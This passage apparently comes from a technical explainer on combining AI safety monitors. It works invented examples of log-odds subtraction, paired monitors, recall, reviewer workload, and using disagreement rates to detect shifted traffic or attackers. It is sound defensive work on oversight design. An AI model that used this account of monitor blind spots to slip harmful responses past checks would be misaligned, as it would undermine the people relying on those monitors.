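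A team could approximate this by subtracting the baseline's log-odds from those of its exchange monitor. Suppose the context cue points to "bad" and the response cue to "acceptable" in the 80/90 example. The exchange monitor's log-odds are 2.20 − 1.39 = 0.81, or a 69% chance that the response is bad. Subtracting the baseline's 2.20 leaves −1.39, or 20%, the same as the response-only monitor. In hint matching with balanced hints, the baseline's log-odds are zero, so the subtraction changes nothing. With real monitors, errors in either set of probabilities would affect the result, and the subtraction would also remove any signal from the prompt that remains valid in deployment.

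Running two monitors requires no new training data. In the invented example, the two monitors together caught 415 of the 500 harmful responses in the left-out datasets, and both flagged 260 of those. Raising an alarm only when both monitors flag a response gives a recall of 52%. Also sending every disagreement to a perfect reviewer would raise recall to 83%.

The reviewer's workload depends on how rare harmful responses are. If one response in a thousand is harmful and each monitor has a 1% false positive rate, then in a million responses the monitors will disagree on up to 19,980 acceptable ones and about 310 harmful ones. The reviewer would read as many as 64 acceptable responses for each harmful one. That workload is realistic for a larger model but probably not for a person.

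The team can also track the rate of disagreement for signs that its traffic has changed. In the 80/90 example, the two monitors disagree on 26% of responses before the context cue fails and on 50% afterwards. The team can combine this check with novelty detection, which *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) explores for unusual inputs. A few attackers would barely change the overall rate, so the reviewer still has to examine individual disagreements.
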